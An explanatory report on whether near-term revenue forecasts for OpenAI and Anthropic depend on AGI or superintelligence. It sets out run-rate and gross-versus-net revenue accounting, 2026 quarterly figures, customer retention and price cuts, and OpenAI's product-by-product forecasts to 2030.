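# Do near-term revenue forecasts for AI companies depend on superintelligence?

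## What a revenue forecast is, and how one could depend on superintelligence

A revenue forecast is an estimate of how much money a company will earn from its customers in a future period. Investors use forecasts to judge what a company is worth, and lenders use them to judge whether it can repay. Companies, banks and investors expect the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), above all OpenAI (which makes the chatbot ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes a rival, Claude), to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2028 to 2030. Some leaders in the industry also expect machines as capable as people within a few years, and far more capable ones after that. This raises the question of whether the revenue forecasts can come true only if such machines arrive first.

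### One business, three revenue figures

Revenue is what a company earns from customers over a stated period, before subtracting costs. A company that sells $10 billion of software and spends $12 billion making and running it has revenue of $10 billion and a loss of $2 billion.

Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a year, usually by multiplying the latest month by twelve. Anthropic uses a variant, which *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) describes from the company's prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic multiplies the past 28 days of usage fees by 13, which covers 364 days, and adds one month's subscription fees multiplied by twelve. It warns in the prospectus that the result is not a forecast, that holidays can swing it, and that it can include money from customers later found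 to be breaking the company's usage rules. Investors still treat run-rate revenue as the clearest signal of demand for AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*.

Revenue also depends on how a developer counts sales through partners. Much of Anthropic's business passes through the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google, which bill the customer and keep a fee that Reuters calculated at about 16 cents on the dollar in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic uses gross counting, which records the whole dollar as revenue and the fee as an expense. Under net counting, a developer records only its own share as revenue, here 84 cents.

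An invented company shows how far apart these measures can lie. Suppose its sales grow by 10% a month and customers pay $100 million over the calendar year. Half of that comes through a cloud platform that keeps 20 cents of each dollar, or $10 million in all. December, the best month, brings in about $13.3 million. The company can now truthfully announce any of these:

| Headline figure | How the company gets it |
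|---|---|
| $90 million | The year's revenue, net of the platform's fee |
| $100 million | The year's revenue, gross |
| $160 million | Gross run-rate revenue: December times twelve |

The $90 million and the $160 million are two ways of counting the same year, but anyone who compares them will see growth of 78%. The same confusion has occurred in the real market. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), OpenAI's run-rate revenue for September 2026 was put at both near $70 billion and near $50 billion, mainly because someone had tried to make the higher figure comparable with Anthropic's.

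"Revenue in 2028" and "run-rate revenue by the end of 2028" are different predictions, and for a company growing by 10% a month the run-rate figure is about 60% higher. Forecasts can also be wrong about the growth rate. Sales that rise 10% a month more than triple in a year, and after four years they are 97 times as large. No business keeps that up for long, so the main task in forecasting is deciding when growth will slow. Some forecasters start from the products and multiply expected customers by what each will pay. Others start from a large total, such as the world's spending on software or on wages, and guess what share AI will take. Their choice of total often reflects how capable they expect AI to become.

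### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches or beats people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it similarly but requires the systems to be "highly autonomous" and to outperform people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organization RAND, lists eight definitions from the forecasting literature. Some use a typical worker as the standard, and others use the best experts alive.

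Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in virtually every field. On a call with investors in July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, similarly defined it as AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way" and said it was now in sight, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Doubles Yearly Revenue to $12 Billion* (2025).

Recursive self-improvement is a process rather than a level of ability like AGI or superintelligence. AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round of research faster, and so on. Zuckerberg reported "glimpses" of Meta's systems slowly improving themselves. In February 2026, OpenAI described one of its models as the first to be instrumental in its own creation. Sarma and colleagues reserve the term for the automation of all or nearly all AI research and development.

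A forecast can depend on AGI, superintelligence or recursive self-improvement without depending on the other two. A forecast that AI companies will collect a tenth of the world's office wages by doing most office work requires something close to AGI, but the systems need only be as good as ordinary accountants and programmers. A forecast that includes income from medicines no human laboratory could have found may require superintelligence, at least in biology. Recursive self-improvement brings in no revenue by itself, since customers pay for models and not for how a company made them. But it could raise sales if automated research produced a much better coding assistant, even one well short of AGI. A forecast that twice as many companies will buy the coding assistants already on sale requires none of the three.

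A new capability does not guarantee sales. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when people use it widely, and when it changes the economy. Law, regulation or strategy could keep a very capable system inside the company for some time. People may also expect long gaps between these stages. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but their median date for the full automation of labor was 2116. Revenue depends on wide use, so a revenue forecast is partly a claim about what AI will be able to do and partly a claim about how fast customers will adopt it, and a forecaster can be wrong about either.

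### Three kinds of dependence and a test

A forecast depends on superintelligence most plainly when the forecaster says the figure assumes that superintelligence or AGI will arrive, as in "We expect $500 billion in 2030, provided AGI arrives in 2028."

A forecast has an implied requirement for superintelligence if it doesn't mention superintelligence but the company could not reach the predicted revenue without it. For example, an analyst might predict 2030 sales greater than what the world now spends on software and office wages combined, without explaining what customers would be buying. An implied requirement is harder to find than a stated one because the reader has to compare the forecast with what customers could plausibly pay for less capable AI.

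A forecast can depend on superintelligence indirectly, even if the products are ordinary. This happens when the forecast revenue requires money, computing power or better models that are available because people believe in superintelligence or are trying to build it. For example, a bank might expect sales of office software to grow fivefold, which would require data centers that only investors hoping for superintelligence are willing to finance.

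One test for all of these is whether the forecaster would lower the figure on learning that superintelligence will not arrive by the forecast year. Suppose an analyst forecasts $200 billion of sales in 2029 from coding assistants and office subscriptions, based on expected customers and prices. That analyst would have no reason to change the forecast. Another analyst, who reached $1 trillion by assuming that AI will run whole companies better than any human manager, would have to start again. The figure each analyst gives after learning this is a conditional forecast, meaning one that assumes something does or does not happen. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions to policymakers for a related reason, which is that policymakers can learn little from a probability alone about how their own choices would change the outcome. The size of the cut matters as much as whether there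 is one, and it depends on how likely the forecaster originally thought superintelligence was.

The test works only if the forecaster has worked out what the figure requires. A forecaster who hasn't will leave the figure unchanged even when it is impossible without superintelligence, so the test will miss the implied requirement. The forecaster also has to understand that "no superintelligence by 2030" is compatible with models that improve every month, and even with AGI. One who takes it to mean "AI stops improving in 2027" will cut the figure for a different reason, and the cut won't show that the figure depends on superintelligence. If a figure seems to depend on AGI instead, the same question can be asked about AGI.

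To test whether a forecast depends indirectly on superintelligence, we have to imagine that everyone learns superintelligence is not coming. If only the forecaster learned this, investors would keep paying for data centers and the forecast might not change. But if investors learned it too, they might put some of their money elsewhere, and revenue might fall as a result.

### Where the question comes from

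In the spring of 2019, the journalist Connie Loizos asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how the company planned to make money. Altman replied that it had never had any revenue and had "no idea how we may one day generate revenue". He said OpenAI had made a soft promise to investors that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to "figure out a way to generate an investment return". When the audience laughed, Altman said that this was really what would happen.

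The remark is a revenue forecast without a number, and AGI is its stated assumption. Without a generally intelligent system, there is nothing to estimate. Even so, OpenAI had set up a profit-making arm that March to raise billions of dollars, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. By October that sum looked small compared with what OpenAI thought it would need, according to Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*.

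Brian Merchant starts from Altman's answer in *AI Generated Business*, a December 2024 report published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Merchant argues that OpenAI used the promise of AGI in place of a business model. Until it released its image generator DALL-E and then ChatGPT, the company had no plan for earning money, and its leaders believed that AGI would solve that problem. Merchant reviews OpenAI's announcements in order and finds that it talked about AGI most when it needed funds or attention. AGI became central in the 2018 charter, as the company prepared to restructure, and appeared in the headline of the 2019 Microsoft announcement. In July 2024, when investors were starting to doubt the returns on AI, OpenAI returned to the subject with a five-level scale of progress whose top level was AI that can do the work of an organization.

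The timing does not fit perfectly, since Merchant notes that OpenAI left AGI out of its announcement of a far larger Microsoft investment in January 2023. We also cannot tell from timing whether a claim is a sales pitch or a sincere belief, and Merchant grants that many of the people involved are sincere about the risks of AI. The difference hardly matters for a revenue forecast, because companies buy the same computers with the investors' money either way.

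By Merchant's own account, OpenAI went on to sell products much more ordinary than AGI, including a paid version of ChatGPT, access for software developers, and licenses to large employers. The biggest buyer of these licenses was the accounting and consulting firm PwC. Merchant's evidence therefore supports indirect dependence much better than it supports the claim that customers were paying for AGI. Merchant also doubted that the products would be worth their cost to businesses. That doubt looks less justified now, since OpenAI's run-rate revenue has risen from $3.4 billion in mid-2024 to nearly $50 billion.

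Sales growth is the main support for the opposing view, that the forecasts describe ordinary software sales growing fast. Much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Most of these businesses pay by the amount they use. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it expects such usage fees to remain "the substantial majority" of its revenue for the foreseeable future, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. On this view, a forecaster needs to assume only more customers and heavier use by each of them, not superintelligence.

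The opposing view is persuasive about what companies will sell, but it leaves open how much they can sell. Under usage pricing, revenue rises with the amount of work customers hand over, and customers hand over more as models become able to do it. At some point between today's sales and the largest forecasts, further growth may require AGI, or something beyond it, even though companies would still bill for the same units of use. Where that point lies is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between forecasts.

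### Why the years 2027 to 2030 matter

"Near-term" here means roughly 2027 to 2030. Many of the large revenue forecasts are for those years, as are the earliest serious predictions of AGI. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues noted that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years. The forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was then about 2033, using a lower bar than most definitions of AGI. The test would be nearly useless for a 2050 revenue forecast, because most forecasters would already have assumed very capable machines. Well-informed people disagree about whether such machines will exist between 2027 and 2030, so they can also disagree about what the same revenue figure assumes.

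The window also leaves little time for sales to follow an invention. Electricity took two to four decades to show its full effect on productivity after American factories first adopted it. Software spreads much faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But a company that built a superintelligent system in late 2029 would still have to test it, find the computing power to run it for customers and persuade them to rely on it before the end of 2030. Superintelligence would have to come very soon to add much to revenue in 2027 or 2028, but it could come somewhat later and still add to revenue in 2030.

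## What customers have paid for so far

Nothing OpenAI and Anthropic have sold so far is superintelligent, so their sales show how much AI companies can earn without superintelligence. Those sales have grown very fast. Anthropic took in $41 million in all of 2023, and at its October 2026 pace it takes in that much in under five hours.

### Revenue and run-rate revenue

Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because Anthropic had to disclose its accounts before it went public in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, and most of its figures come from people who have seen what it tells investors.

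Anthropic's revenue rose to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to ITWeb (2026). It reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) puts the third quarter alone at $16.96 billion. OpenAI's revenue was much higher than Anthropic's in 2025, at $13.1 billion according to The Daily Upside, but Anthropic overtook it in the second quarter of 2026.

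| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | about $5.7 billion | about $10.4 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | $18.3 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion | about $27 billion |

Anthropic's first-quarter figure comes from Fortune (2026). OpenAI's is calculated from the 18% revenue growth between the first and second quarters reported in ANI's *OpenAI continues to report heavy losses as revenue rises*. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, while OpenAI's rose from 18% to about 50%.

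Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, more than $30 billion by April 6 and more than $47 billion in May, according to company announcements that Willison (2026) collected. It passed $65 billion in July. It was $71 billion by September 30 and $81 billion by October 31, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). In the twelve months to September, Anthropic actually earned about $35 billion, half its run-rate revenue at the end of that period.

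OpenAI's run-rate revenue passed $20 billion in 2025 and $40 billion in August 2026, and reached almost $50 billion by the end of September. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

### Putting both companies on one basis

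When customers buy through cloud partners, Anthropic counts the full sale as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of these sales. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, said in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that the choice depends largely on which company controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the seller. It signs the contract with the customer, controls the price and pays the cloud company a fee, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 招股书披露生态打法* (2026). When a customer buys OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI counts only its 20% cut, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*.

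Subtracting partners' fees would lower Anthropic's revenue by about 6 to 10%, a source familiar with its finances told Axios. The 2025 accounts support that range, since Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid its partners $351 million in fees that year, or 7.6% of its revenue.

| Measure | Anthropic, gross | Anthropic, net | OpenAI, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | $17.0 billion | $15.3–15.9 billion | about $10 billion |
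| Run-rate revenue, end of September | $71 billion | $64–67 billion | almost $50 billion |
| Latest run-rate revenue | $81 billion (October) | $73–76 billion | $50 billion (November) |

Anthropic is well ahead on either basis. The comparison may even slightly favor OpenAI, which early in 2026 was reporting its sales before subtracting the 20% of revenue it paid Microsoft, according to The Decoder.

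Converting OpenAI's figures to gross counting is harder, and trying to do so seems to have contributed to the mistaken $70 billion estimate for September. According to Hürriyet Daily News, a person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the estimate, which CNBC had reported as $68 billion, included partners' gross revenue. Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* instead attributes the estimate to investors who had put OpenAI's sales at $40 billion in August, heard that sales had grown by 70%, and added 70% to the $40 billion.

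The second explanation fits the figures better. Adding 70% to $40 billion gives exactly $68 billion. But CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says* reports that the 70% covered growth since the start of July, so the investors had counted July's growth twice. If sales grew by 70% to reach $50 billion, they started at about $29 billion, which fits OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, or $27 billion a year. Gross counting would have needed to add almost $20 billion, but a person familiar with the numbers told Semafor earlier in the year that it would add at most $8 billion. Both causes may have contributed, but a forecaster who starts from $70 billion instead of $50 billion will start 40% too high.

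### What customers bought

Anthropic charges usage fees for each token its models read or write. A token is a piece of text about the length of a short word. These fees brought in about $3.8 billion in 2025, compared with $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters. Usage fees still made up around 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express (2026).

Khaleej Times attributes Anthropic's growth particularly to Claude Code, a coding agent. A programmer gives a coding agent a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent works through the steps itself. Each step uses tokens, so one task can cost far more than a question to a chatbot. According to IT之家, the top-spending 5% of Anthropic's business customers using Claude Code paid about twenty times as much per month in the third quarter as an ordinary business customer without it. Comparing the heaviest users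 with ordinary ones exaggerates the difference, but it shows how large a bill can get without a flat fee.

OpenAI depends more on chatbot subscriptions. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Advertising in ChatGPT began in 2026 and has reached run-rate revenue of $3 billion. Sales to businesses make up a growing share of revenue, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*.

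### Large customers and net revenue retention

By the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 had paid at least $1 million, and about 250 had paid at least $10 million. The 11,900 together paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Sacra (2026). That is an average of $2.2 million each. The other 26% came from about 40 million smaller customers, who paid an average of roughly $230.

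Anthropic used to rely heavily on a few customers. Two of them supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 the top five supplied about 36%. By the third quarter, the top five's share had fallen to 21%. Their payments roughly doubled over those six months, from $1.7 billion to $3.6 billion, but payments from all other customers more than quadrupled, from $3.0 billion to $13.4 billion.

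Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time, as Muppidi and Hirsch note in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. Meta, one of the largest, has been looking to use Claude less as it develops its own models. Anthropic also expects to lose some revenue by enforcing its terms. It estimates that 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $2 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking them. These probably include other AI developers training their models on Claude's answers, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

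Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%. This measure is the amount that customers from a year ago pay now, divided by what they paid then. It excludes new customers and counts customers who have left as paying zero. Suppose a company had three customers last year, who paid $60, $30 and $10. This year the first pays $700, the second pays $200 and the third has left, while a new customer pays $400. Payments from the original customers have gone from $100 to $900, so net revenue retention is 900%. Total revenue, which includes the new customer, has gone from $100 to $1,300.

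The example is close to Anthropic's real proportions, since its revenue also rose about 13-fold over twelve months. If Anthropic measured retention over the same periods, existing customers supplied about two-thirds of its growth and new ones the rest.

Retention is this high partly because many customers started recently. A bank that spent $5,000 on a trial in August 2025 and then gave Claude Code to all its programmers counts as an existing customer whose spending soared, but it can expand from a trial to all its programmers only once. If its spending kept growing ninefold each year, a bill of $1 million would become $729 million after three years.

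### Why sales grew

Most of Anthropic's growth came from heavier use by existing customers. At OpenAI, too, revenue rose by half in the third quarter, while the number of paying ChatGPT users rose only slightly. We still need to know why customers' usage grew so much.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) distinguishes between progress, meaning better models, and diffusion, meaning the gradual spread of existing models. Diffusion normally slows after a few years, but growth driven by progress can last as long as models keep improving. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined run-rate revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. The paper suggests that the latest acceleration may have come from coding agents becoming good enough for many more customers, around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5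 in late 2025. ChatGPT is a precedent for this. OpenAI's revenue was only $28 million in 2022, and its run-rate revenue reached $1 billion in 2023.

Anthropic's slower third quarter also suggests that model quality matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, Zvi argues that users disliked several of Anthropic's models from that period and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Zvi also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Anthropic released a better-liked model, Claude Opus 5.5, on September 22, and its run-rate revenue rose 14% in October.

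But competition cannot explain the whole slowdown. A customer who switches from Claude to GPT-6 moves money from Anthropic to OpenAI, but growth in the two companies' combined revenue also slowed, from about 75% in the second quarter to 48% in the third. In dollars, their combined revenue grew slightly more in the third quarter than in the second. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation. October's increase is evidence against that, but three months of growth at October's 14% rate would come to 48%, which is about the third quarter's pace and far below the spring's.

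OpenAI's sales also followed its releases. They surged after GPT-6 came out in September and then stalled, which people familiar with the matter largely blamed on the lackluster debut of the next model, GPT-6.2. That can be only part of the reason, because sales were already flat in October and GPT-6.2 didn't come out until mid-November.

Another explanation is that AI companies sell as much as their computers can produce. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote that its revenue growth had closely tracked its computing capacity, according to LexisNexis' *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025*. Revenue and capacity each slightly more than tripled in 2025. More computers let OpenAI serve more customers, but OpenAI also orders computers because it expects more customers, so we can't tell from the match which caused which.

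Anthropic's third quarter is a better test of whether more computing capacity would speed up its growth. The company spent $5 billion on extra short-term capacity, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026), but its growth still slowed. Computing costs rose from 55% of revenue in the first half to almost 60%. A shortage of capacity may still have held Anthropic back earlier, as the investment firm AG Dillon argues.

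### Falling prices

Customers have been using more AI partly because it has become cheaper. Prices for leading American models fell by almost a quarter in the weeks after mid-July 2026, according to Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*. *Anthropic and OpenAI roll out cheaper models amid intensifying AI race* (Singh, 2026) reports that both companies released cheaper models within hours of each other on September 22, under pressure from low-cost Chinese models.

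Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Opus 5.5, down from $5 and $25 for Opus 5, according to Qazinform's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with 40% lower costs* (2026). Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run overall and does most work as well as Fable 5.1, its top model at the time, which cost $10 and $50. OpenAI priced GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10 and the smaller GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50, each half the price of its GPT-5.6 predecessor, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic And OpenAI Launch New AI Models With Lower Prices, Increased Power* (2026).

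A customer who moves from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 pays 60% less per token, and has to use two and a half times as many tokens to keep Anthropic's revenue from them steady. Anthropic's revenue rose in October, so extra use more than made up for the lower prices. OpenAI's flat revenue in October and November could mean that demand stalled, or that customers used much more AI at much lower prices. We can't tell which without figures for how many tokens OpenAI sold.

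Price cuts make revenue a poor guide to how much work AI is doing, and they mean customers must use AI more for a company to meet a revenue forecast. If prices halve, a company needs twenty times as much use to earn ten times as much revenue.

### What buyers gained

If customers are spending more than AI is worth to them, some of today's revenue will not last. The consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and found that 40% had cut costs by less than 10% with AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. Bain summarized the result as "the value didn't arrive", which is a stronger conclusion than the number supports. An 8% saving can be worth far more than the price of the software, and a company that uses AI to build more products may gain a lot without cutting costs. The survey came out around June 2026, and Anthropic's customers spent 47% more in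 the following quarter.

There are clearer signs that buyers think they are paying too much. In a Capgemini study, 59% of executives at large companies said they planned to use more open-weight models over the next year, as AI costs exceed their budgets. Companies can download these models and run them on their own computers, often for much less. Even OpenAI's Sam Altman called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

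Some of the spending may be accidental. An AI consultant told Axios that one client had mistakenly spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. If this secondhand account is true, the mistake added about $6.5 billion to Anthropic's run-rate revenue, because Anthropic multiplies recent usage fees by 13.

Companies that switch to cheaper models may still find AI very useful. The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic could then fall short of a forecast even if AI improves as quickly as expected, because other developers would be doing the work for less.

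### Sales ten times larger

Anthropic's and OpenAI's net run-rate revenues total about $125 billion. Ten times that would be $1.25 trillion a year, or about 1% of the world's economic output in 2025.

You and Bye think sales would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if the models stopped improving now, because many potential customers have yet to adopt them. They add that if combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if progress stops then. They don't give a calculation for this, and past sales can't confirm it, because both companies have released new models every few months. Nobody has seen how much sales would grow if the same models stayed on offer for a year or two. The closest thing to a test came in autumn, when OpenAI's sales were flat, but that lasted only two months and followed large price cuts.

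More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, already pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. The number of these customers cannot double, so tenfold revenue growth from this group would have to come mostly from larger bills. There is more room to add customers in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies, where just over 30% pay that much.

If Anthropic grew its revenue tenfold through larger bills alone, its average large customer would pay $22 million a year, up from $2.2 million. Only about 250 customers now pay $10 million or more. If a programmer costs $200,000 a year, $22 million would pay for 110 programmers. A bank with 5,000 programmers might spend that much on a coding agent that made each of them slightly faster. A company with 150 programmers would spend it only if the agent could take over most of their work or produce something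 worth as much.

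## OpenAI's forecasts to 2030, product by product

In a July 2026 presentation to investors, OpenAI predicted that its revenue would grow almost tenfold in four years, from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*. OpenAI doesn't publish its long-range forecasts. Journalists learn of them from leaked documents and investors, so we know more about the totals than about the reasoning behind them.

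### How the 2030 figure doubled

In 2024, OpenAI projected revenue of $100 billion for 2029, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show*. By early 2025, it had raised that projection to $125 billion and added one of $174 billion for 2030. It has revised its forecasts several times since.

| Version | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $29 billion | $54 billion | $86 billion | $174 billion |
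| Autumn 2025 | about $30 billion | about $60 billion | $100 billion | about $200 billion |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $62 billion | | $284 billion |
| July 2026 | $36 billion | | | $350 billion |
| December 2026 | $35 billion | $105 billion | | |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to grow revenue from $4 billion to $174 billion*. The second row's 2030 figure comes from press reports, and the rest of that row comes from the growth rates in Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*.

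In February 2026, OpenAI raised its revenue forecast for the next five years by about 27%, according to The Information, a technology news site. The figures for 2026 and 2027 hardly changed, so nearly all of the increase must have been for 2028 to 2030. OpenAI's 2025 revenue came within about $100 million of its forecast, so recent sales do little to explain the increase. Part of it seems to be advertising. In early 2025, OpenAI expected $25 billion in 2029 from free users and other new products. By April 2026, it expected $53 billion that year from advertising alone.

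Later revisions also raised the forecasts for nearer years. July's forecast totals $840 billion for 2026 to 2030, of which $454 billion falls in 2027 to 2029. If OpenAI expected its growth to slow each year, the July figure for 2027 was at most about $90 billion. By December, the company was forecasting $105 billion for 2027, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026).

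These press accounts report assumptions about user numbers, new products and shares of existing markets, but none about AGI or superintelligence. The full documents could contain other assumptions, and the forecasts could still implicitly require AGI or superintelligence, so we have to check what each product line would need to meet its forecast.

### What subscriptions and business sales require

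OpenAI divided its revenue differently in the two versions of the forecast we have details for. Through the API (application programming interface), software developers build OpenAI's models into their own products and pay for what they use.

| Product line | Early 2025 forecast for 2029 | February 2026 forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer ChatGPT | $50 billion from subscriptions | about $150 billion |
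| ChatGPT and other sales to businesses | no separate figure | $70 billion |
| API | $22 billion | $47.5 billion |
| Agents | $29 billion | no separate figure |
| Free users and other new products | $25 billion | $15 billion, including hardware |

The February figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

Subscriptions need the least new technology. Epoch AI calculates that earning $50 billion a year would take 210 million subscriptions to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month. About 100 million people already pay for ChatGPT, though some are on cheaper plans. OpenAI would have to double the number of paying users and get all of them to pay the Plus price, which is a hard sales problem.

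OpenAI forecasts combined revenue of $117.5 billion from its API and business lines in 2030. Anthropic's sales suggest that companies can earn sums of this size from existing AI. Its run-rate revenue reached $81 billion in October 2026. If usage fees still make up about 80% of that, they bring in about $65 billion a year, which is more than OpenAI expects from its API in 2030, even after subtracting the fees Anthropic pays its partners.

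It is less clear that OpenAI can win enough of these customers while competing with Anthropic. OpenAI's share of business spending on AI fell from about 50% in 2023 to 27–29% in early 2026, according to FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and IPO Valuation*. PitchBook (2026), a private-market research firm, calls business customers "the market that OpenAI is losing". If OpenAI's share stayed at 28%, businesses would have to spend about $420 billion a year on AI for OpenAI to earn $117.5 billion.

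An estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gives a rough idea of how good AI would have to be for that. Epoch AI assumes that current and near-term AI makes people 10% more productive at work they can do remotely. That work accounts for perhaps 20% of the world's $110 trillion economy, or $22 trillion, so the improvement is worth $2.2 trillion. If AI companies collect a tenth of this, they earn $220 billion. Epoch AI calls its inputs speculative.

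On the same assumptions, spending of $420 billion would require a 19% improvement in productivity instead of 10%. Reports of July's $350 billion forecast don't break it down by product. If the extra $66 billion all came from businesses, and OpenAI's share were still 28%, the improvement would have to be about 30%. An assistant that made office workers 30% more productive would be far from AGI. But these percentages are averages over all remote work in the world, including work at companies that don't use AI. An average of 30% by 2030 would require companies to adopt AI very widely, or AI to raise its users' productivity by much more than 30%.

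OpenAI expects $15 billion from devices and other new products in 2030, about 5% of its total forecast revenue. It is developing devices, including a smart speaker, and could ship the first in spring 2027. Sales will depend on whether people want another device in their homes, and AI does not have to surpass human experts for people to want one.

### What agents require

Of OpenAI's products, agents come closest to needing AGI. In early 2025, OpenAI expected revenue from agents to grow from $3 billion that year to $29 billion in 2029, nearly a quarter of its total. According to FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025), it planned to charge $2,000 a month for basic agents, $10,000 for software development agents, and $20,000 for "PhD-level research" agents.

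To earn $29 billion in a year, OpenAI would need to sell about 1.2 million agents at $2,000 a month, or about 120,000 at $20,000 a month. A company would pay $240,000 a year only for an agent that could do the work of an expensive specialist with little supervision. Such an agent would have to be as good as skilled people in a few occupations, which is still short of AGI. It wouldn't have to be superintelligent, because OpenAI based its plans on prices that resemble human salaries.

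The $3 billion for 2025 was weak evidence of demand. SoftBank, a Japanese company and one of OpenAI's main investors, planned to spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's agents and other products, so its purchases alone could have supplied the whole amount.

OpenAI reportedly lowered its forecast for agents in autumn 2025, even as it raised its forecast for total revenue. The February 2026 breakdown has no separate line for agents. OpenAI still sells them, and coding agents have become a large business, but customers pay for them through usage fees and subscriptions, so the revenue probably now falls under the API and business lines. Very few of the sales so far resemble the original plan, in which a company would pay $20,000 a month for an AI researcher.

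### Why advertising needs users and advertisers

OpenAI expected advertising, its largest new source of revenue, to bring in $102 billion in 2030, or 36% of the $284 billion total, according to The Information. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives forecasts of $2.5 billion in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030. Advertising appears to be part of the consumer line, because the four lines in the February breakdown already add up to $282.5 billion. If so, it would make up about two-thirds of consumer revenue, leaving about $48 billion for subscriptions.

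OpenAI assumes that 2.75 billion people will use its products every week by 2030, so $100 billion in advertising revenue would be about $36 per user. ChatGPT now has about 1.2 billion weekly users and advertising run-rate revenue of $3 billion, or about $2.50 per user. The number of users would have to grow 2.3-fold and revenue per user about 14-fold.

OpenAI wanted a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but had only 910 million early in 2026. It still raised its target for 2030 from 2 billion to 2.75 billion, about a third of the world's population.

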